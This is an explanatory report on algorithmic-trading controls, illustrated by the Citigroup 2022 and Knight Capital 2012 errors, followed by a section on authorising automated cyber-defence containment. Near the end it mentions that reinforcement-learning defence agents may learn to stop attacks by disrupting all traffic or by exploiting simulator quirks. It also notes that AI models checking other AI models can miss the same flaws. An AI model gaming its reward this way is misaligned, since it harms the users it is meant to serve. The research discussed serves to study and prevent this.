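Suppose a trader wants to sell 50,000 shares at £10 each but types 5,000,000. The algorithm splits this into 10,000 child orders of 500 shares and sends one about every three seconds over London's trading day. The firm's limits for a child order are 10,000 shares and £100,000. Each order is worth £5,000 and is a twentieth of either limit. Its price is close to that of the last trade, so it passes the collar, and one message every three seconds is far too few to trigger a message limit. All 10,000 orders pass, and if the price holds, the firm sells £50 million of shares, a hundred times what the trader intended.

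A £1 million limit on the parent order would have stopped it before the first sale. ESMA therefore expects firms to limit parent orders as well as child orders.

It also expects a check on the running total of child orders, because the algorithm can be faulty even when the parent order is correct. If the trader correctly types 50,000, the first hundred child orders complete the sale. But if the algorithm fails to register that the sale is complete, it may keep selling, as happened in 2012 at Knight Capital, a US broker. The parent order and each child order would still be within their limits, but a check on the running total would stop the 101st child order.

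### Tight limits and loose limits

ESMA expects firms to use quantitative data to calibrate each limit, meaning to choose its level, and to record their reasons. It also expects them to consider the type of trading, the instrument's price, liquidity and volatility, the trading venue, how much risk the firm is willing to take, and the full range of signals that might drive the algorithm, including those from AI models.

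Suppose an algorithm sends 100,000 legitimate orders a day. If the firm sets a limit that one in a thousand of them exceeds, it blocks 100 legitimate orders every day, and somebody has to examine each one or lose the trade. If the firm instead sets the limit at ten times the largest legitimate order, it blocks none of them. That limit would stop an order of the largest size that was mistakenly multiplied by 100. It would not stop the same error in an order one-twentieth that size, because the result would be only five times the largest legitimate order.

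Blocking a good order can also cause a loss. In May 2018, according to the PRA, a client asked Citigroup to transfer a holding by buying and selling the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. The software did not treat the two orders as a pair. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, just before the closing auction ended. They saw the rejected sale too late. The purchase pushed up the closing price with no sale to balance it, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

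Loose limits cost less from day to day, which may be why firms tolerate them. In 2016 the broker Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $12.5 million over limits so high that they were ineffective, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). The SEC found that the firm had caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. Finextra's *Merrill Lynch pays $12.5m fine over mini-flash crashes* reports that one limit was 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could have equalled 63 days of normal trading. A limit set as a percentage of a stock's average daily volume avoids this problem because it is automatically lower for stocks that trade less.

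ESMA expects firms to keep statistics on their controls, including at least how often each one triggers over a set period, and to use them when revising the limits. The count alone is ambiguous, because a limit that never triggers may be too high or the algorithm may be working well. A firm would learn more by also recording how many of the blocked orders were real errors and how often traders overrode a soft block. In 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors found that managers in part of its European share-trading business did not monitor these overrides.

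A count of zero can also mean that the control is off. In January 2021 Citigroup disabled some checks that another of its systems already performed, and a software bug switched off others, including the duplicate-order check. In May an algorithm began sending about 600 orders a second in one share. The exchange noticed before Citigroup's monitoring staff, who had received no alerts because the control that should have produced them was off. By the time Citigroup's staff stopped the algorithm, it had generated 1,066,493 child orders, about half an hour's output at that rate. ESMA expects firms to test their controls before use, after a major change to the algorithm that governs them, and after any event suggesting they may not work as designed.

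### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's notice describe a much larger error that the same firm made a year later. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a client wanted to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the risk that Citigroup would take on, a London trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a group of orders entered together.

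The tool traders could use to build such a basket was unavailable, so the trader entered it directly into the firm's order system, PTE. PTE had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 orders in 13 countries, worth $444 billion in total.

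The trader then checked the size in a field that normally showed the basket's value. Because a price feed had failed, the system used a default price of –1. Multiplied by 58 million units, this gave –58,000,000, which looked like the expected number. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader clicked "Execute" without checking them.

At 08:56 a pop-up displayed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard-block warnings, and the rest were soft. A soft block for baskets worth more than $100 million triggered, but because of the missing price data, its warning at the bottom of the list showed only that the system could not find the total value. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading the whole list. A last pop-up showed the total value of the remaining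 orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm.

The sell orders went to Citigroup's algorithmic trading system, CitiSmart, where an algorithm began executing them in small pieces scheduled over the rest of the day.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trader created them by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks in PTE stopped them | 58 | $248bn |
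| CitiSmart did not accept them | 7 | $7bn |
| They reached the selling algorithm | 284 | $189bn |
| CitiSmart suspended them during selling | 242 | $163bn |
| They stayed available until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

The official accounts appear to conflict on how much was blocked. The FCA's press release gives $255 billion, but the hard blocks stopped $248 billion. The other $7 billion consisted of seven orders that CitiSmart did not accept because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. These orders did not fail a size limit, so $248 billion is the better measure of what the size limits achieved. The same seven orders are why $196 billion left PTE but only $189 billion reached the algorithm. The last two rows add up to $1.4 billion less than $189 billion because they exclude the shares that the algorithm sold.

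Citigroup's monitoring staff did not stop the sale. CitiSmart issued 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each order over $25 million, but the alerts did not block any orders. The team that usually read them was on leave. The desk covering for it was calling colleagues and checking newswires to find out why the market was falling, and did not pass the alerts on. Another team, whose system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, reported the problem by email at 09:31.

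By then the trader had found the mistake. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk screen, expecting to see a positive exposure of $1.075 billion, but saw a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the remaining orders at 09:10:30. Within five minutes of the start of the sale, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

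The trader approved this action three times, by clicking "Execute", overriding the warnings and confirming the total, without catching the mistake. PTE's hard blocks stopped every order worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares, regardless of how much attention the trader was paying, but they did not cover smaller orders.

The trader approved the basket in 2022 even though the last pop-up was short and showed the total, so the pop-up's design may not be to blame. The trader did eventually catch the error, but only after seeing its effect on the firm's position. Frequent warnings may have taught traders to dismiss them. After a smaller error in November 2020, a trader who had closed a warning in PTE told the firm that traders often received it because of problems with market data and price limits. Still, the FCA believes that well-designed pop-ups give traders a chance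 to pause and review an order, and nobody has published how many earlier errors Citigroup's warnings had caught.

The $2 billion hard limit on each order was too high, at about 12,000 times the intended basket's average order of $166,000. Three days after the incident, Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million. That alone would not have been enough, because 349 orders just below $250 million would total $87 billion. The London desk also lacked a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, by then set at $4 billion, which would have rejected the entire $444 billion basket. The London desk got the same limit on 13 May 2022.

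A limit on orders larger than 95% of a share's average daily volume would also have blocked the whole basket. London applied this limit to orders sent straight to the market, but not to those sent through CitiSmart's algorithms. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that the old setting would have reduced the amount sold.

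In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), the PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The German regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's German firm €12,975,000. Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024) reports that the German firm had outsourced the monitoring and management of its algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for it.

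In Zawya's *Citigroup fined 14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses*, the bank attributes the matter to "an individual error". One person made the typing mistake, but the PRA fined the firm for four years of weaknesses in its controls, about which it had repeatedly warned the firm. The firm had fixed most of the problems its own reviewers identified, but London still lacked the basket limit that New York had used for nine years.

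## Watching the system and shutting it down

An algorithm can pass every pre-trade control and still do something nobody intended. Firms therefore also have people who watch the algorithms as they run and can stop the trading.

### Five seconds to raise an alert

Article 16 of RTS 6 sets out the EU and UK rules on monitoring. Whenever a firm is sending orders, it must monitor all algorithmic trading under its code, including its clients' trading, in real time for signs of disorderly trading. A firm that trades in several markets must monitor them together, because an algorithm that seems normal in shares may be building up an enormous position in futures.

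The firm's systems must generate an alert within five seconds of the event that causes it. This is an upper limit, because the European Commission says in the preamble to RTS 6 that alerts should be as instantaneous as technically possible. Staff must then act as soon as possible with reasonable effort and expense, but their response has no fixed time limit. A firm could therefore meet the five-second limit even if a trader took ten minutes to respond to the alert. In 2022, Citigroup's staff received alerts within seconds and still did not stop the sale.

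Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and either risk management or another control team independent of the trader have to watch it. The two are likely to make different mistakes. The trader knows what the algorithm is supposed to do and can probably spot odd behaviour sooner, but has a reason to let a losing algorithm run for another few minutes. The independent team has less at stake, but may find it harder to tell an unusual strategy from a broken one.

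The independent watcher can be an outside company, as long as it does not report to the trader and can challenge what the trader does. ESMA does not count the head of the trading desk as independent. It also rules out the IT department, which it says lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader. Regulators, exchanges and clearing firms must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must test its contact procedures periodically. In its 2025 review, the FCA found that some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for their pre-trade and post-trade controls, which could leave staff unsure who should act on an alert.

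Article 17 adds a check on the firm's own records. The firm must be able to calculate its exposure in real time. It must also compare its trading logs with the records it receives from exchanges, brokers and clearing firms, in real time if those records arrive that fast. If a faulty program fails to log its own trades, the exchange's record will still show them.

### What a kill switch stops

Under Article 12 of RTS 6, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all venues where it trades. It must also know which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can withdraw one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

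Cancelling orders achieves little if the algorithm is still running, because it can replace them within milliseconds. Article 14 therefore requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or the whole trading system. The PRA expects firms to have both manual and automated kill switches, which stop trading or block users' access. ESMA expects firms to respond to alerts in ways they have defined in advance, which might mean stopping an algorithm only in one instrument, in one market or for one client.

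Under RTS 6, each firm decides who may use the kill switch and writes a policy on its use. Compliance staff must have direct access to the switch or be able at all times to contact somebody who does. Restarting always requires a person, because an automatic restart could trigger the same fault again. The PRA expects the firm's written procedure to identify who can authorise a restart and what they should consider. The firm should also test the switch periodically, including how quickly the procedure takes effect. Timing only the software could miss the slowest step, which may be finding somebody willing to use the switch.

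A kill switch does not reverse completed trades. If an algorithm has bought £30 million of shares by mistake, the firm still owns them after the algorithm stops, and somebody has to decide whether to sell them, keep them or offset the risk. RTS 6 requires the firm to plan how to manage its open orders and positions, and the PRA expects the firm to specify in advance what happens to outstanding orders.

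Stopping an algorithm can also cause a loss. Suppose a bank buys £50 million of shares from a client and uses an algorithm to sell £50 million of index futures, so that a fall in the market costs it little. If somebody stops the algorithm after it has sold £20 million of futures, £30 million of the shares are left unprotected. A 2% fall in the market would then cost the bank £600,000, even if nothing had been wrong with the algorithm.

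When a large market maker stops, its offers to buy and sell disappear, and other investors get worse prices or can't trade. If prices are already falling, this can make the fall steeper. The market maker may also have agreed with the exchange to keep offering prices. The PRA tells risk managers to plan for algorithms that stop unexpectedly as well as for ones that run out of control, because either can take exposures over their limits or cause the firm to breach its obligations. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading.

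### When the exchange stops trading

Exchanges have their own automatic stops, which work whether or not the firm at fault has noticed the problem. After the Flash Crash of May 2010, US exchanges introduced a circuit breaker for individual shares. The breaker paused trading in a share for at least five minutes if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*.

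Its successor, known as limit up-limit down, prevents trades outside a band of permitted prices. If a share trades at $50 and the band is 5% either side, nobody can buy it at $53, whether a person or a program placed the order. The bands are combined with trading pauses, which the SEC says allow for more fundamental price moves. In the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the exchanges that run the system found no need to recalibrate the bands. In 2026 the SEC approved phased price bands for overnight trading, which the exchanges expected to begin on 6 December.

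Other halts cover a whole market. South Korea's two main share markets stopped for 20 minutes on 15 October 2026 (Silva, 2026, *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading*). Korea also has a milder measure, called a sidecar, that suspends only orders from programs. On 19 February 2026, it held up program buy orders on the Kosdaq market for five minutes (Kim, 2026, *Buy-side circuit breaker activated on Kosdaq after sharp surge on Thursday*). It takes effect when index futures are up at least 6% and the index itself at least 3% for one minute. Thailand's exchange went further on 4 March 2026, after an 8% fall triggered a halt. It asked its members not to use program trading for the rest of the day once the market reopened, according to the news site MGR Online (2026).

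All these measures respond to prices. They can give people time to think when a market is moving violently, but they may not detect a firm that is trading enormous quantities by mistake at fairly stable prices. They also stop traders who have done nothing wrong.

### What a delay costs

The loss from a runaway algorithm is roughly the rate at which it loses money multiplied by the time it keeps running:

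loss ≈ rate of loss × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose an algorithm loses £20,000 a second. The alert appears after five seconds, the trader takes a minute to decide, and the shutdown takes another five seconds. Over those 70 seconds, the firm loses £1.4 million. Halving the time to detect the fault would save £50,000, while halving the time to decide would save £600,000. The five-second rule therefore covers only a small part of the delay, and a firm could save more by deciding in advance when staff should stop an algorithm than by speeding up its alerts.

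Staff often have to decide before they know whether anything is wrong. In the same example, if stopping a healthy algorithm would cost £100,000 and it would take another minute to find out whether this one is faulty, waiting that minute would cost £1.2 million if it is faulty and nothing if it isn't. On average, it is cheaper to stop immediately if the chance of a fault is greater than about one in 13. Traders who expect criticism for every needless stop will probably wait for much stronger evidence.

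An exposure limit works however slowly people react. If software rejects any order that would take the algorithm's position above £10 million, a 5% fall in the price costs the firm at most £500,000, whether somebody notices after ten seconds or an hour. But the limit caps only losses from holding a position. An algorithm that repeatedly buys a share at £10.01 and sells it at £9.99 loses 2p each time without holding much. To stop that automatically, the firm needs a limit on losses or on how many times the strategy can run.

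### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The broker Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. It lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of unintended trading, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in SMARS, the program that split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent them to the market. SMARS still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders if anything had activated it.

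In July 2012 Knight prepared new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order. Knight began installing the code on SMARS's eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check, and nobody did. The flag activated the new function on seven servers but activated Power Peg on the eighth.

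Between about 08:01 on 1 August and the start of trading at 09:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not review them, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, 212 customer orders triggered Power Peg, which sent child orders for each one without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the the customer orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 a second.

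At the open, senior staff saw a large position building up in the "33 Account", which temporarily held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where it was coming from. Their main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened and was not connected to order entry. It generated no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so users had to know them already. It also fell behind when volumes were high, which made its reports inaccurate that morning.

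Knight had no procedure for responding to such an incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the unwanted trading increased.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it did not own and would have to buy back. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) gives the final trading loss as $461.1 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the incident. Knight also took a $143 million charge for the damage to its brand and competitive position. The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty in its first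 enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

### Which controls would have stopped it

Several ordinary controls could have prevented or greatly reduced the loss. The SEC identified most of the gaps in this table. The timings for the exposure limits are estimates based on the average pace of Knight's trading.

| When | Control | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | Retest Power Peg after moving its counter | Reveal that Power Peg no longer stopped |
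| Late July 2012 | Have a second technician check the installation | Find the missed server before it traded |
| 08:01 on 1 August | Treat the emails as alerts | Give staff 89 minutes to find the fault before the open |
| The first excess order | Compare orders leaving SMARS with those entering it | Block the order |
| After about a second | Enforce the 33 Account's $2 million limit in software | Keep the unwanted position near $2 million |
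| After a few minutes | Enforce a limit of, say, $500 million on the whole firm | Keep the position near $500 million |
| When staff saw the position | Follow a written rule on when to disconnect | End the trading in minutes |

Knight had already set the $2 million limit on the 33 Account, but had not connected it to any control that could block orders. Its final long and short positions totalled $6.65 billion, having grown by an average of $2.5 million a second. Knight lost about 7% of that total. At the same percentage, it would have lost about $140,000 if software had stopped it at the $2 million limit, or about $35 million at $500 million.

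Knight had a price control on SMARS that restricted orders to within 9.5% of the best price in the market. The control did not apply to orders that Knight received before the open for the opening auction, which included all 212 orders. Even if it had applied, it would not have limited the number of trades at ordinary prices.

Knight had also missed a chance to find these gaps. In October 2011 one of its desks lost nearly $7.5 million after using leftover test data to generate real quotes. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from other systems. When it assessed its compliance with the Market Access Rule, it listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

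Opinions differed on how much the exchanges' safeguards had helped. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said the new circuit breakers and the rules on cancelling trades had limited the impact, according to CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012). The Industry Working Group, made up of exchanges and trading firms, wrote in *File No. 4-652; SEC Technology and Trading Roundtable* (2012) that prices had not moved enough for these measures to stop the trading before it did significant harm.

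The numbers mostly support the industry group. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak's *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* reported that day that trading paused in only five stocks and that the New York exchange cancelled trades in six. Yet the SEC later found 37 stocks in which Knight did more than half the trading and the price moved by over 10%. The circuit breakers measured price changes over five minutes, and some of those moves may have taken longer. FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* reports that the breakers, as introduced in 2010, took effect only 15 minutes after the open. If that was still so in 2012, they were off for the first third of the incident, which may also explain part of the difference.

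The working group proposed that each exchange should also track every member firm's exposure and cut off any firm that went over its limit. Trading would resume only after an authorised person at the firm had confirmed by voice. The exchange would add up the size of the firm's positions in each share, whether long or short. On that measure, Knight's exposure reached $6.65 billion. Subtracting the short positions from the long ones would have given only $350 million, which might not have alarmed anyone. But each exchange sees only the trades on its own market, so a firm could stay under the limit on every exchange while its total grew. The group suggested studying a combined control at the US clearing house.

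Participants at the SEC's roundtable that October generally supported kill switches at exchanges but did not want them to trigger too easily. Anna Ewing, Nasdaq's chief information officer, warned against seeing them as "the big red easy button" (BusinessTech, *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”*, 2012). An exchange that cut off a healthy firm of Knight's size would have removed a tenth of US share trading from its usual route.

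### What a supervisor can do in time

A well-prepared supervisor could have prevented most of Knight's loss. Suppose an alert had appeared after five seconds, and a trader with clear authority had taken thirty seconds to recognise the problem and five more to disconnect SMARS. At the average rate of $170,000 a second, Knight would have lost about $7 million, or 1.5% of the actual loss.

In those forty seconds, SMARS would still have made about 59,000 trades. A more attentive trader might have shortened the thirty seconds, but could not have responded to an alert before it appeared. Only a check in the path of the orders, installed before the market opened, could have blocked the first excess trade.

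## Authorising automatic responses to cyber-attacks

Automated cyber-defence software must first work out whether an attack is happening, whereas a pre-trade control only has to compare an order with a numerical limit. An organisation that lets this software act alone is therefore approving how much evidence it needs before acting, as well as which actions it may take.

### One isolation, step by step

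Microsoft has published the time of each step in the 128-second response at QNET, a direct-selling company. A user had opened a malicious file, which made a legitimate Windows program fetch more code from the attacker.

| Time | Step | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 09:23:20 | Detection | Two detection engines raised alerts within the same second |
| 09:25:02 | Decision | The software combined the alerts, found no sign that the attack had spread, and selected isolation |
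| 09:25:16 | Start of playbook | The software began the same isolation that an analyst could have started by hand |
| 09:25:28 | Isolation | The computer lost every network connection except the one to Microsoft's security service |

The decision took 102 seconds of the 128-second response, and the isolation took 12. Waiting thirty seconds for an analyst's approval would have made the response less than a quarter longer. However, the 128 seconds are counted from the first alert. Microsoft's timeline puts the opening of the file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker may have had a foothold for much longer than two minutes.

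To decide, the software needs a measure of how likely the alerts are to reflect a real attack. Microsoft uses the detector's precision, the share of its detections that turn out to be real attacks. The company's documentation gives a minimum of 99% for containment actions, but Microsoft has quoted 99.99% elsewhere. At 99% precision, one automatic containment in 100 hits something harmless, compared with one in 10,000 at 99.99%.

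The software must also check what the customer allows. Customers can exclude particular accounts, devices and network addresses from automatic action, though Microsoft advises against it. Automatic isolation covers only staff workstations. On critical servers, such as those that check logins, the product blocks particular kinds of traffic and leaves essential functions running, according to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*. Cutting off a login server completely could do more damage than the attack would in the meantime.

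After the software acts, the security team sees a banner on the incident's page and an entry in a log of actions. A Windows laptop displays a message telling its user about the isolation. A Mac user gets no message and finds only that the network has stopped working, which could lead the help desk to look for the wrong fault.

Staff can then undo the action from the same log without waiting for the isolation to expire, as Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains. But this can fail if a laptop sends all its traffic through a company VPN (an encrypted connection to the office network), because isolation can cut the laptop off from Microsoft's service too, and the order to release it may never arrive. Microsoft supplies a script that forces a release, but trackr.live notes that it works only on sufficiently updated versions of Windows. An organisation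 should therefore test the release before relying on it.

### Playbooks, vendor-run containment and agents

A fixed playbook runs the steps its author wrote whenever its conditions are met. It might quarantine a computer, block traffic or revoke a password. Staff can read the whole sequence before they approve it. In Check Point's playbook *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)*, for example, an administrator can tick a box to require approval for each isolation, and can set a separate duration for automatic isolations. Clearing that box lets the playbook isolate devices without a person's approval, so it deserves as much scrutiny as raising a hard limit in a trading system.

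A playbook runs the same way even in unusual situations. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that a badly configured platform may mistake normal behaviour for an attack and disrupt services by isolating the source. The guidance recommends that developers and legal or compliance experts help security staff decide what to automate. It describes these platforms as usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team, although such organisations probably have the fewest people to respond manually.

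When a vendor runs containment, it decides what counts as an attack and which response fits. Microsoft first runs new detectors in an audit mode and then releases them gradually. Its customers benefit from evidence gathered on many other networks, but Microsoft can later change the policy they approved. They may not even have approved it deliberately. According to trackr.live, the preview of automatic isolation is on by default for customers who already use attack disruption and meet the technical requirements.

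The third arrangement is an agent that chooses among responses. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) define agentic defence by who has discretion. A playbook carries out a response that a person selected in advance, while an agent assesses the context and selects one itself. They regard fully agentic systems as largely conceptual or at an early stage. Microsoft's software seems to meet much of their definition already, though its choices are narrow. At QNET, it selected isolation from several possible actions without prompting anyone for approval.

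Many experimental agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives rewards for good results. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on a virtual network with an automated attacker and simulated users. The agents had to keep the attacker out of computers while disrupting service as little as possible. They did better overall than a policy of hand-written rules and came closest to the performance of human operators.

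The simulated users matter because an agent can defend a network by disconnecting everyone. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that without realistic users in training, agents may learn policies that stop attacks but badly disrupt normal traffic. They may also exploit quirks of the simulator and then behave unpredictably on a real network. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) brings training closer to real conditions by using a network with real software and security flaws, but its "operational network" is still an emulation, with no real attackers or users.

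CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, and the Alan Turing Institute studied this kind of autonomous defence after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and found no system in operational use. *COHORT* (2026) still describes most defensive agents as working in abstract simulators or running reactive playbooks. The evidence is stronger for automating a related task, finding and patching software flaws. Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a 2025 contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws. The organisers accepted patches for 68% of those they found. However, a wrong patch in the contest could not disrupt a working system, such as a hospital's computers.

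Some companies have gone further than the research might suggest. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?*, which covers a March 2026 conference, reports that PayPal had dropped human-led defence in some cases where it had high confidence. The security chief of Nationwide Building Society said at the conference that he would not yet let an agent lead his defence. *Is an AI SOC Safe to Trust?*, on a security vendor's site, cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 14% of respondents let AI close alerts with no human involved. That figure does not measure automatic containment, which carries a different risk, since wrongly isolating a computer interrupts somebody's work rather than leaving an attacker undisturbed.

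Playbooks and vendor-run containment were therefore in use in 2026, while agents with broad discretion were mostly still in the laboratory. The public evidence for automatic containment is thin. Microsoft has published individual cases and its 99% standard but, according to trackr.live, no overall false-positive rate. In one case, its product blocked an Akira ransomware attack about half an hour after the attack began, which was much slower than the response at QNET.

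### When to act without asking

Suppose a detector reports a possible attack, and p is the probability that the attack is real. The software can contain it immediately or wait for an analyst. Let C be the cost of a wrong containment, and H the harm averted by not waiting. Acting immediately saves H if the attack is real and costs C if it isn't. It is therefore better on average when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

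p > C / (C + H)

If isolating a healthy laptop costs $200 in lost work and waiting for an analyst would allow $50,000 of damage to a compromised one, the software should isolate the laptop when the probability that it is compromised is above about 0.4% (200 ÷ 50,200). If isolating a healthy critical server would cost $500,000, and waiting would still allow $50,000 of damage, the threshold is about 91% (500,000 ÷ 550,000). The software could therefore reasonably isolate a laptop but not a server on the same evidence.

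Making the action easier to reverse lowers the threshold. If a tested rollback reduces the cost of a wrong server isolation to $50,000, the software should act at 50%. Having an analyst on duty raises the threshold, because H is only the harm done during the wait. If a quick analyst reduces H to $5,000, the threshold rises to about 4% for the laptop and 99% for the server without the rollback.

An organisation can estimate C from past outages, but H is largely a guess about what an attacker would have done. An attack on a critical server could well do $5 million of damage while everyone waits, which would lower the threshold from 91% to 9%. Security staff who want more automation therefore have a reason to assume severe attacks, while managers who would suffer an outage have a reason to assume mild ones. Requiring both groups to write down their figures before they argue about the threshold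 would help.

The rule is also valid only if the analyst would eventually make the right decision and each mistake costs the same however many there are. The second condition fails if a faulty detector isolates 5,000 laptops at once. Each isolation might then cost far more than $200, because whole departments would stop working and the help desk could not release all the laptops promptly. Like a trading system, a containment system needs a cap on how often it can act.

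### Why an accurate detector is usually wrong

Suppose a network produces 100,000 suspicious-looking events a day, of which ten are attacks. A detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. On an average day it flags 9.9 attacks and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless events, so about 1% of its alerts are real attacks (9.9 ÷ 1,009.8).

Under the decision rule, 1% is high enough to justify isolating the laptop but far too low to justify isolating the server. In theory, isolating a laptop after every alert would avert about $495,000 of harm a day and cost about $200,000 in wrong isolations, but employees would probably demand an end to the practice within a week.

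A detector that catches 99% of attacks is therefore very different from one with 99% precision. To reach 99% precision in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in a million. A manager who reads "99% accurate" in a sales brochure should ask which of these two measures the 99% refers to.

Combining detectors helps if they make different mistakes. If a second, equally accurate and fully independent detector also flags the event, the probability of an attack rises from 1% to about 50%. A third such alert raises it to 99%. This is presumably why Microsoft combines signals from computers, email and user accounts rather than acting on a single alert.

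But detectors often make the same mistakes. An administrator's maintenance program may trigger all of them because it runs unusual commands on many computers. Suppose the second detector flags 20% of the harmless events that the first flagged, instead of 1%. If both detectors raise an alert, the probability of an attack is then about 5%, not 50%.

Ghanem makes a related argument about using AI models to check other AI models. Let b be the chance that one model produces a flaw in a given situation, and t the chance that another fails to detect it. People tend to estimate the flaws that escape both by multiplying the two average rates. The correct figure adds a covariance, which is positive if the same situations are hard for both models:

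escape rate = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

Models from different suppliers may share training data, so buying from two vendors does not guarantee independence. Ghanem proposes measuring how often the models fail together on known flaws, and repeating the test whenever either model changes. A team could test detectors the same way, using recorded attacks and ordinary maintenance work.

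Attackers can also exploit automatic responses. If an attacker knows that a certain pattern of traffic makes the software isolate a payment server, creating that pattern may be the easiest way to take the server offline. The probability of wrongly isolating the server is then higher than accidental errors alone would suggest.

### Writing the envelope

The security team from the earlier example, which lets software isolate staff laptops for up to four hours, could write its action envelope like this. The figures are illustrative.

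| Field | Staff laptops | Payment server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class of action | Isolate from the network | Isolate from the network |
| Assets covered | All except 40 named laptops | One named server |
| Confidence needed | 25% | 95%, and only if the duty manager has not answered within two minutes |
| Most actions allowed | 20 an hour | One a day |
| Duration | Four hours | Fifteen minutes |
| Reversal | Automatic at the end, or earlier by any analyst | Automatic at the end; staff test it monthly |
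| Accountable person | Head of workplace technology | Head of payments |
| Expiry of permission | After a year, or when the detection model changes | After three months, or when the detection model changes |

At a threshold of 25%, the team accepts isolating up to three healthy laptops for each infected one. This is much stricter than the 0.4% in the decision rule, but it keeps the number of interruptions tolerable. The cap of 20 an hour limits the damage from a faulty detector. It would also stop the software before it had contained a real outbreak on 200 laptops, so the software should call in a person immediately when it reaches the cap.

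Three recent proposals would have people approve such limits in advance, but each would set them differently. Ghanem assigns each action one of five levels of autonomy, based on its consequences, reversibility and urgency, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate its inputs. Under this scheme, software may isolate a live server without a person's approval only if the organisation has a tested system for restoring it automatically. Only people may change the limits.

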